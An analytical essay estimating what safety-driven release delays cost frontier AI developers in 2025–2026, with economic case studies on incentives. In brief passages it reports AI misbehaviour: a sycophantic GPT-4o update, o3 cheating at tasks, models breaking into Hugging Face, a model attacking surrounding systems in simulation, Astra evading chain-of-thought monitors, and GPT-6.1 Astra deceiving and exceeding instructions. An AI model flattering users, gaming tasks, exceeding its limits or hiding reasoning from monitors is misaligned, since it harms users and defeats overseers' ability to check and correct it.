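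A developer's willingness to join depends partly on what might happen if it refuses. At $50 million a week, a 30-day delay costs $214 million. The model's full 18-week tenure is worth $900 million, so joining pays if it lowers the chance of a government ban that would wipe out all of that value by at least about 24 percentage points. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, despite the order's wording. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a preview in late June, it said that this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default (Center for AI Safety, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*).

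### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Developers had just seen a ban take effect. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected defenders. Three days later, after the government learned of Amazon's findings, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

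At the $140 million a week estimated earlier for a single Anthropic model, 19 days cost about $380 million. The true figure was probably lower, because that estimate uses revenue from later in the year. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, didn't lower its forecast of Anthropic's revenue for May 2027, but it saw a greater risk of a bad outcome and lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 from 88% to 78%. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's central forecast.

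Much of that extra risk comes from uncertainty about how long the ban would last. On 18 June, FutureSearch expected Fable to return around 22 July, but gave it roughly a 10% chance of staying offline beyond the end of January. A ban that long would have outlasted an 18-week tenure and cost about $2.5 billion. Anthropic could plan better for the six-week delay it chose for a newer model in November, though its chief executive said he might extend it (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

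None of these figures include what users lost. Most could use Opus instead, but it was a weaker substitute for people defending computer systems. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that security experts led by Alex Stamos, formerly Meta's chief security officer, urged the government to restore access because the ban hurt defenders more than attackers. If they were right, some of what users lost was protection from harm, and a calculation that treats delay purely as a safety gain would get the direction of the effect wrong.

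Some of the harm continued after the ban ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, so users got Fable back sooner but in a less useful form.

The threat of a ban, like a fine, raises the developer's own loss from releasing a dangerous model. It encourages useful testing only if testing makes a ban less likely. Government testers reportedly examined Fable before its release and didn't tell Anthropic to hold it back. Anthropic maintains that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to the model. If both accounts are accurate, a few more weeks of Anthropic's own tests might not have prevented the ban. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that OpenAI would hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order. That would delay releases without necessarily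 making them safer.

### Models that reached Europe late

European rules have also delayed AI models, though usually without an order to withdraw them. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the relevant parts of the Act were not in effect for most of the period studied.

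The percentages don't measure how much Europeans lost, because they combine models that came late with models that never came, and many of the missing models had good substitutes. UK users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. EU users did once, when Claude 3 Opus became available to them on Anthropic's consumer website 71 days late. Even then, European software developers could use the model as soon as American ones.

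The delay to Claude 3 Opus puts a rough upper limit on what European consumers were worth to Anthropic only if the company could have met the rules sooner by spending more. In that case, it chose to lose ten weeks of subscriptions rather than spend the money. Meta delayed or withheld 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies. It gave many of its models away, so it may have had less revenue to lose by waiting.

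Delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that the companies had become more commercial, with better legal teams and more reason to sell everywhere, or that regulators had made the rules clearer. If the first explanation is right, European sales had grown large enough to justify paying for earlier compliance. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, who wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules. Policymakers would also need to estimate how much harm the rules prevent, which GovAI's count of late releases doesn't measure.

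## Comparing the method with release decisions of 2025 and 2026

Between April 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made several well-documented decisions that traded time against safety. An outsider can use the company's revenue at the time to estimate roughly what each delay cost it, or what a longer one would have cost.

These estimates follow the worked example where possible. For OpenAI, they assume that the gross margin is 30% and that older models would have earned half of the gross profit anyway. In April 2025 the company's revenue was below $1 billion a month, so C, the cost of a week's delay, was at most $35 million for a flagship model. Its revenue of $2.1 billion in February 2026 gives a C of $73 million, which is probably too low for that autumn. For a single Anthropic model, C is an eighth of the company's gross profit, the same share as in the earlier estimate of $140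 million a week.

### OpenAI's shorter tests in April 2025

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing. It reported that staff and outside testers had only days to evaluate powerful new models, down from months. OpenAI was planning to release o3 as early as the following week, and some testers had less than a week to test it. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months in.

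The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

OpenAI didn't delay anything here, so the cost to estimate is what the testing it gave up would have cost, at most $35 million a week. If, as in the worked example, there is a 5% chance of a defect, catching it saves $4.8 billion, and testers find 39% of the remaining defects each week, the best length of testing is about 2.5 weeks. This is longer than some testers had and far shorter than six months.

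The GPT-4 tester's account suggests that some dangers take much longer to find. If testers take eight weeks on average to find a defect, testing saves only $30 million a week at first, which is less than the week costs, so a developer that counts only its own losses would skip the test. If the developer also counts the $45 billion of harm to outsiders from the earlier example, the best length is more than 17 weeks. That falls to about four weeks if users also lose $150 million for each week they wait. A developer could therefore use this method to defend almost any length of testing, unless it also had to show how quickly its testers find defects.

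OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. METR wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time, using only simple agent software, and had found it inclined to cheat at tasks. There is no public sign of a major accident that longer testing would have prevented. That is only weak evidence that the shorter tests were sufficient, because a developer that skips a test for a 5% risk will see no accident 19 times out of 20.

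### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI described the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its automated evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version while others keep the old one. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

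Delaying the update would have cost very little because GPT-4o was already on sale, so the company would have lost only the profit the update added. If the update added 1% of gross profit (an illustrative figure), a week's delay would have cost about $700,000, and two more weeks of testing about $1.4 million. The extra testing would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a $50 million loss by three percentage points.

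The cost of delay therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI went ahead. The company had no good test for the problem, and it gave the testers' impressions less weight than the numbers it did have. A more accurate estimate of C wouldn't have corrected either mistake. OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is testers' impressions rather than measurements.

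### Anthropic's four-month hold on Mythos

In October 2026, Amodei answered a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that one of these decisions delayed the general release of its Mythos-class models. Anthropic had the models in February 2026 but waited until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, Anthropic limited access to a few selected partners that protect computer systems.

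Anthropic's gross profit averaged about $530 million a week in the first half of 2026. An eighth of that is $67 million, so a hold of four months, or 17 weeks, cost about $1.1 billion. However, a model that exists in February isn't necessarily ready to sell that month. If ordinary testing and preparation would have taken six weeks anyway, the safeguards account for 11 weeks and about $740 million. Payments from the selected partners would reduce the figure further. On the other hand, an eighth may be too small a share for a model this far ahead of its rivals.

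Amodei described the loss in terms of time: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He had a reason to stress the sacrifice because he was defending his company's record, but the dates support his claim. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which Anthropic says nearly matches Mythos at exploiting security flaws, customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only 47 days, not counting the government-ordered shutdown. A February release would have given Anthropic about six months before GLM-5.3 launched. It might also have led to an earlier GLM-5.3 launch, since competitors can train on a public model's answers.

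Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, although its new models were on general sale for only three days that quarter. The company could evidently grow quickly without selling its best model to everyone. But it might have grown faster with the model on general sale, so the revenue figures can't show what the hold cost.

### OpenAI's August 2026 pause

OpenAI slowed its work after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and slowed it further on 7 August because Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. The company had no public release date for Astra at that point (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), so the length of the delay is hard to measure.

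The interruptions differed in length:

- Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly and then reviewed each task separately.
- The two-week pause in reinforcement learning covered some of Astra's training.
- The hold on its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, lasted until 28 August.
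- A significant number of the paused internal tasks with Astra were still waiting on 18 August.

Customers noticed little of this at the time because OpenAI kept working on its existing products, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model was Critical and acknowledged delaying parts of both its development and release. During one evaluation, Astra had found and used two previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

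The measures announced on 7 August can't have delayed the release by more than 27 days, although the earlier pause in training may have added to the total delay. At $73 million a week, two weeks would have cost OpenAI $145 million and 27 days about $280 million. The work would justify a 27-day delay if it lowered the probability of a $5 billion private loss, the figure in the worked example, by 5.6 percentage points.

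OpenAI may never have made such a calculation, because its framework required sufficient safeguards for a Critical model regardless of cost. The work changed the model's behaviour in tests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that testers disguised to get past its training, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These results can't be converted directly into a share of the expected loss, because an attacker can try many times and Astra can do more damage when an attempt succeeds.

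One result was worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors check. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

Some of the cost continued after the release. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, and it runs a similar system on customers' tasks when Astra uses tools. At February's revenue and a 30% margin, OpenAI spends about $340 million a week on computing for users. If a quarter of that needs monitoring (an illustrative share) at the same 20% rate, monitoring costs $17 million a week, or about $180 million over the 75 days before the next flagship replaced Astra. That is more than a two-week delay would have cost. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's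 most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the safeguards also block some legitimate defensive work.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* called the delay perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos from general release for the same reason, so the claim could be true only if "slowing a model" means slowing its development.

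### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

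Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models and more often exceeded its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so the delay is measured to the release of its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out in October, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an improved flagship. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and stayed on sale, so C was probably lower than for a delay to a whole new generation. If the existing models would have earned 80% of the profit, each week of delay cost $29 million, and the cancellation cost between $70 million and $195 million. Cancelling was then cheaper for OpenAI if a release carried at least a 4% risk of a $5 billion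 loss.

A developer that releases a flagship model every couple of months can afford to cancel one, because it loses sales only until the next is ready. If the successor had been a year away, the same decision would have cost about $1.5 billion. OpenAI also limited the loss by cancelling only the larger model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists prices for GPT-6.1 Sol, the smaller model, so it did go on sale.

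GPT-6.2 Astra made up for at least some of the lost improvement. It scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). OpenAI also cut the price by 20%.

Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the cancellation. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He was arguing for a fixed limit on risk that applies whatever the cost of delay. He also noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm, so an outsider can't check whether it exceeded such a limit.

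Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not fix the cause. Good scores on the same tests therefore wouldn't be enough to show that OpenAI had fixed the problem in a successor that arrived within weeks. Barez wanted independent oversight, and Jackson similarly argued that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

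### What Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026

Amodei's second essay on pacing AI development described four restrictions on Anthropic's own work, alongside proposals for coordination across the industry. One is the 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. The other three affect different models or uses, and of these, only the postponement of pretraining has a stated length.

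Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was too slow.

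Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it improves its misuse classifiers, which it found were below the standard that more capable models need. This has delayed some launches, but the company hasn't named the models or given an end date.

Anthropic also delayed giving its staff full use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The essay calls the delays to commercial release and internal use "costly" but gives no figure for either.

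Some news reports combined the release and pretraining decisions. Johnson wrote that Anthropic was delaying the public release of its latest model and limiting employees' use of it, and that this gave researchers six more weeks. The six-week delay is to the pretraining of a model that doesn't exist yet. The headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) refers to a release, but the article describes a delay to training. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) gets the distinction right, and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that customers can still buy all of Anthropic's current models.

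Postponing pretraining doesn't reduce sales now, but it will reduce them later if it delays the next generation's release. A new generation usually underlies several products, so the weekly loss would be closer to Anthropic's $550 million than to the $140 million for a single model. If the release is delayed by the full six weeks and rivals don't wait, the loss at $550 million a week is $3.3 billion. If another task would have held up the release for three of those weeks anyway, the loss is half that.

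If rivals slow down by the same six weeks, Anthropic loses only roughly $170 million, the interest on about $10 billion of profit. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His reasoning assumes that the others keep going. Johnson interpreted the delay as a nudge to those companies to support a wider halt. Whatever its motive, Anthropic therefore has a financial interest in persuading them.

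The pause on general releases costs about $140 million a week if it delays one model. A second delayed model would add less than that, because some customers would have bought only one of the two. The limit on internal use does not directly reduce sales. If it slowed Anthropic's research by 10% for four weeks, the next release would be at most 0.4 weeks late, at a cost of $56 million.

Anthropic is also giving up staff time. It had already moved dozens of technical employees from training and running its models to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. At an illustrative $1 million a year each, 100 people cost about $12 million over six weeks. Their work on new models would probably have been worth much more, and losing it could delay the next generation even after pretraining begins.

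### Why the share price rose

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after Amodei published the essay. A single price movement isn't enough to conclude that investors thought the delay cost nothing or that it made the company more valuable.

Anthropic's shares had been trading for only six days. Researchers usually measure the effect of news on a share price by first estimating, from months of earlier prices, how the share moves with the rest of the market, and then subtracting that movement. Anthropic had no such record, and a newly listed company's share price often swings while investors decide what the company is worth.

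According to Nolan, rumours also circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown. Because the market had been closed since Friday, Monday's opening price reflected two days of rumours as well as the essay.

Investors may also have taken the delay as a sign of a strong model, since a company has more reason to tighten security around something valuable. If they expected the delay to cost $3.3 billion but also concluded that the next model would add $60 billion to Anthropic's value, the shares would rise even though the delay would still cost $3.3 billion. The price could also rise if investors had feared a longer pause. Anthropic had reportedly warned in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon valuable models, so the price may already have reflected some of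 that fear.

Even a delay that lost Anthropic $3.3 billion would be hard to see in its share price. The company raised $81 billion in its share sale. If the whole company were worth only ten times that, the loss would be about 0.4% of its value. If the share price typically moved 4% in a day (an illustrative figure), a 0.4% drop would be a tenth of an ordinary day's movement.

The earlier study of product delays covered 101 firms. Averaging over that many cases reduces the random part of the price movement by a factor of about ten. A similar study of AI developers would need many more announcements from listed companies than there have been so far.

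### What the decisions reveal about the price of time

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a cost-of-delay calculation for any of these decisions, and no other AI developer appears to have done so. Both companies have described costs publicly without giving monetary amounts. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost of its August measures, and its 20% estimate for monitoring is a share of computing, not a sum of money. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up revenue and lead, but he did not quantify either.

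Economists sometimes infer the price people put on something from their choices. A firm that delays a release by t weeks for safety work presumably expects the work to save more than C × t plus the work's direct cost. A firm that declines to delay presumably expects the work to save less than that. So a delay puts an upper limit on C and a refusal to delay puts a lower limit on it, but both limits depend on how much the firm expected to save. If OpenAI expected to save $300 million by delaying Astra for four weeks, it valued a week at less than $75 million. If it expected to save $3 billion, we can conclude only that it valued a week at less than $750 million.

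Assuming that the firm chose the best possible length of testing gives a single figure instead of a limit. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

C = k·p·(L − F)·e^(−kt)

where k is the rate at which testers find defects, p is the chance of a defect, L − F is the saving from catching it, and t is the length of testing. Take k as 0.5, L − F as $4.8 billion and t as the 27 days from 7 August to Astra's release. If OpenAI thought the chance of a defect was 5%, it valued a week at $17 million. If it thought the chance was 20%, the answer is $70 million, close to the estimate from its revenue. The dates alone can't distinguish a company that puts a low price on time from one that is very worried about its model.

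The comparison between OpenAI's decisions in 2025 and 2026 has the same difficulty. In April 2025 it cut testing short and shipped an update that its testers doubted, and in September 2026 it cancelled a flagship model. Its cost of delay roughly doubled in between, so a fall in that cost probably doesn't explain the change. OpenAI may have seen a greater danger in 2026 or had stricter rules. A company with a fixed release gate doesn't compare the two costs when it stops a release, so its decision shows only that C wasn't high enough to make it abandon the rule.

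Firms also delay for reasons other than preventing accidents. They may want to keep researchers from leaving, avoid a government order or improve their reputation before a share sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances have sometimes dictated its choices in ways that aren't obvious to outsiders. If a model would have been late anyway because of a server shortage or a bug, a safety delay costs the firm nothing and isn't evidence of its priorities.

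Outsiders also hear mostly about the delays that companies choose to announce. Amodei himself cited the hold on Mythos when defending his company's record. Developers have much less reason to publicise the tests they skipped, and the details of OpenAI's shorter testing in 2025 came from people who spoke to a newspaper. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" as well as ad hoc decisions to slow down. The cost of predictable delays would also be easier to estimate, because outsiders would know the planned date.

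The table lists each decision with a rough estimate of its private cost under the assumptions above. The first two rows give the cost of testing that OpenAI chose not to do.

| Decision | What the developer delayed, and for how long | Rough cost to the developer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shortens testing of o3, April 2025 | Nothing; some testers had less than a week | Up to $35 million for each extra week | Release on 16 April |
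| OpenAI ships the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Nothing, despite testers' doubts | About $700,000 for each extra week | OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days |
| Anthropic holds Mythos-class models, February to June 2026 | General release, about four months | $740 million to $1.1 billion | General release on 9 June |
| OpenAI pauses parts of its Astra work, August 2026 | Some training for two weeks or more, some internal use, and the release by an unknown time | $145 million for two weeks, $280 million for 27 days | Release on 3 September with stronger safeguards |
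| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An improved flagship, by 17 to 47 days | $70 million to $195 million | GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining, November 2026 | The next generation's training, at least six weeks | $170 million if rivals wait too, up to $3.3 billion if they don't | New start planned for January 2027 |
| Anthropic pauses general releases, announced November 2026 | New frontier models, until misuse classifiers improve | About $140 million a week for one model | No end date announced |
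| Anthropic limits internal use, announced November 2026 | Full staff use of one model, for an unstated time | No direct loss of sales; $56 million if research slows by 10% for four weeks | Further testing and stronger monitoring |

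## How stating a delay price changes safety spending

AI developers have published no figures on this, so outsiders can't directly observe how stating a cost of delay affects a safety budget. There are plausible arguments that it increases safety spending and plausible arguments that it reduces it.

A stated price may reduce safety work because averted harm is harder to measure than delay. In the worked example, the two-week test costs $110 million each time the developer runs it, and it finds a defect in 3% of cases (a 5% chance that the defect exists, times a 60% chance of finding it). In the other 97%, the accounts show the cost and no benefit.

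A stated price may also increase safety spending, because it makes slow testing look expensive. If each week of delay costs $50 million, a company can more easily justify hiring testers, starting tests earlier and automating them. A manager who vaguely fears that any delay would be ruinous may find that the actual cost is lower.

A correct figure for the cost of delay leads managers to test longer if their earlier guess was too high, and less if it was too low. By the earlier formula for the best length of testing, a manager who thinks a week of delay costs $200 million runs no test, and one who thinks it costs $10 million tests for five weeks. If the true cost is $50 million, both should test for 1.75 weeks.

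Suppose managers' guesses about the cost of delay cover the 50-to-1 range that Reinertsen reported, from about $7 million to $354 million, with a guess of twice the true cost as common as a guess of half. They would test for 2.05 weeks on average, and 28% wouldn't test at all. Telling everyone the true cost would shorten the average test by about two days but raise the average gain from testing from $13 million to $52 million per release, before direct costs, because the managers who were skipping tests would start testing and the others would stop testing for too long.

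This assumes that managers have a sensible estimate of the harm and want what is best for the company, but their own pay and promotion may give them reasons to want something else.

### Paying for the task that is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. One example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

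In the model, an employee divides effort between tasks, t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost c(t₁, t₂). The employer sees only a noisy measure of each, x₁ and x₂, and pays

wage = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where β is a fixed salary and the α terms are bonus rates. The employee wants to maximise

expected wage − c(t₁, t₂) − ½ · r · (variance of the wage)

where r is the employee's dislike of risk. The last term is the reason employers don't simply offer huge bonuses, since a noisy measure makes pay unpredictable.

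Let t₁ be the effort a manager puts into releasing a model quickly and t₂ the effort put into looking for dangers. The company can easily record the release date, so it can pay a bonus for releasing early. It has no good measure of averted harm, so α₂, the bonus rate for t₂, is zero. If the manager minds only the total number of hours worked, moving an hour from safety to speed raises the expected wage without making the job any harder. Even a small bonus is then enough to make the manager move every hour from safety to speed.

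Suppose s hours spent on speed are worth $10,000 × √s to the company, and s hours spent on safety are worth the same. On a fixed salary, the manager willingly works 32 hours and splits them evenly as the company asks, which produces $80,000 of value. With a speed bonus, the manager works 50 hours, all on speed, and produces only about $71,000 of value despite the extra hours.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of one task. They also say that an employer can put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another, or restrict what employees do instead of rewarding them. A separate evaluation team is an example of the first approach, and a release gate is an example of the second.

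The model is about pay, and stating a cost of delay doesn't change anyone's pay if the finance department uses the figure only to decide how many testers to hire. The danger starts when the figure is used in performance reviews, which could easily happen. Real managers also care about preventing harm for its own sake, so they would move fewer hours than the model predicts.

### Late parents in Haifa

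A price can also change how people think about an obligation. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents were late. The researchers counted late pick-ups for 20 weeks. After the first four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for being at least ten minutes late. They removed the fine at the start of week 17. The other four centres were the control group.

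| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that before the fine, parents didn't know what the centre might do if they were late too often, so they limited how often they came late. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, less than a babysitter earned in an hour.

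People sometimes cite the experiment too readily as a warning against putting prices on things. Gneezy and Rustichini don't expect every fine to work this way, and they note that a very large one would probably have stopped the lateness. In later surveys about the same situation, people said a fine would make them less likely to be late, although their answers may not match what they would actually do.

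It is also unclear whether the result implies more or less safety work at an AI developer. The fine put a price on being late, and people became more willing to be late. If pricing delay has the same effect on a manager who used to refuse to move the launch date, that manager may decide to buy two more weeks of testing for $100 million, which would increase safety work.

The experiment is more worrying when applied to the price of harm, p × L, which a developer also has to estimate if it weighs delay against harm. If staff previously considered releasing a dangerous model unacceptable, putting the expected loss at $250 million may make them think the company can afford it. If they respond as the parents did, withdrawing the figure later won't restore their earlier attitude. This is only an analogy, though, because the parents paid the fine themselves, whereas the manager would be spending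 the company's money and risking other people's safety.

### Why prevention earns so little credit

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) examines why companies so often start programmes to improve their processes and then abandon them. It draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, oil, chemicals and semiconductors.

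A team that is behind schedule can work longer hours or improve the way it works. Improvement takes months to show results, while skipping maintenance, training or documentation frees time at once and does its damage later. Performance therefore rises before it falls, and by then the team is under even more pressure to skip things. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

Managers can easily overestimate how well pressure works. In one of the paper's examples, a manager demands more output and gets the equivalent of six extra hours per worker each week. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and less web browsing. The other four come from cutting training and improvement, which the manager doesn't see. The manager concludes that the workers had been slacking and that pressure works, and overestimates its effect by a factor of three.

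Pressure also stops people from reporting bad news. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting "the liars' club" because each hid known defects and hoped someone else's would be discovered first. An evaluator at an AI company who knows that delay is priced at $50 million a week has a similar reason to wait before raising a doubt.

The paper's title comes from an engineer at a car company who complained that firms promote people who rescue projects in trouble and overlook those who keep projects out of trouble. Safety testing has an extreme version of this problem. If each test has a 3% chance of finding a serious defect, a manager who runs ten tests has a 74% chance of finding nothing, and may then appear to have wasted more than a billion dollars.

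Putting a price on delay can show the value of some safety work. Suppose a team could spend a week automating its tests, which would delay the current release by a week but save two days on each of the next ten. The delay would cost $50 million, and the later savings would be about $143 million. Without a price on delay, the week could look like a distraction from the launch, even though it is a good investment.

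Stating a delay price only helps safety work that saves time. Staff get visible credit for automating a test, but not for adding one that checks for a danger nobody has looked for. A developer that prices delay carefully and harm vaguely may end up with a very efficient set of tests that covers too little. This is an inference from the mechanism Repenning and Sterman describe. Their evidence is mostly about factories and product development, and they didn't study the effect of stating a delay price.

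### A drilling rig with a known daily cost

The *Deepwater Horizon* was a drilling rig that the oil company BP hired to drill its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. In April 2010 the well blew out. The explosion killed 11 people and oil leaked for almost three months, according to The Independent's *Regulator pins responsibility for Gulf spill on BP but blame shared*.

The well was more than a month behind schedule, and people on the project knew roughly what each day of delay cost. A congressional committee, quoted by the campaign group Oil Change International, put the rig's rent at about $500,000 a day plus contractors' fees. A lawyer for the plaintiffs put the daily cost at $1 million, according to Insurance Journal's *BP Executive Says Internal Oil Spill Probe Did Not Weigh Cost Overruns* (2013). Fred Bartlit, chief counsel to the presidential commission on the disaster, told reporters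 it was $1.5 million (ProPublica). These figures cover only operating costs, so they leave out whatever BP lost by getting the oil later.

*The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, the chapter on causes in the report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, lists nine decisions that increased the risk. Each had a less risky alternative. Seven of the decisions saved the companies time, and it is unclear whether the other two did. BP skipped an evaluation of the finished cement. The contractor Halliburton, perhaps with BP, didn't wait for the results of a stability test on the cement mix. After a pressure test gave troubling and unexplained results, nobody ran further checks on the well.

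One of the nine concerned centralisers, devices that keep the steel pipe centred in the well so cement can flow evenly around it. A Halliburton engineer's simulations suggested the well needed more than the six BP had. BP ordered 15 more, to be delivered by helicopter. John Guide, who led BP's wells team, objected that they would take ten hours to install and that their loose parts might come off in the well. A colleague wrote in an email that "Guide is right on the risk/reward equation", and BP used only the original six.

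At $1.5 million a day, ten hours cost $625,000. The blowout cost BP tens of billions of dollars. If we take $20 billion, fitting the extra centralisers was worthwhile if they lowered the chance of a blowout by as little as one in 32,000. The commission found no sign that anyone had formally compared the risks of the alternatives. So the team had a price for time and only a feeling about danger. (Guide's worry about loose parts may still have been reasonable, and the extra centralisers might not have prevented the disaster.)

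BP's incentives also resemble the multitask model. EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon* reports that Guide's testimony suggested that cutting costs was part of his performance evaluation. When a contractor proposed a standard procedure that would have helped with a later step, Guide replied, "we will never know if your million dollar flush run was needed". He was right, as he would have been about almost any precaution that works. According to EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety*, federal investigators found no comparable performance measure for occupational safety. Such a measure would probably have counted injuries to workers, which are a weak predictor of blowouts.

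The inquiries disagree about how much the money mattered. The National Commission couldn't say whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper. Bartlit first said he had seen no such case, then added that at $1.5 million a day "money enters in". The federal regulator called BP's cost- and time-saving decisions contributing causes. BP's own investigators didn't look at the budget. Mark Bly, who led them, told the court he couldn't recall discussing it, so their report was unlikely to identify the daily cost as a cause.

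I would not blame the blowout on the rig having a daily price, because every hired rig has one and very few wells blow out.

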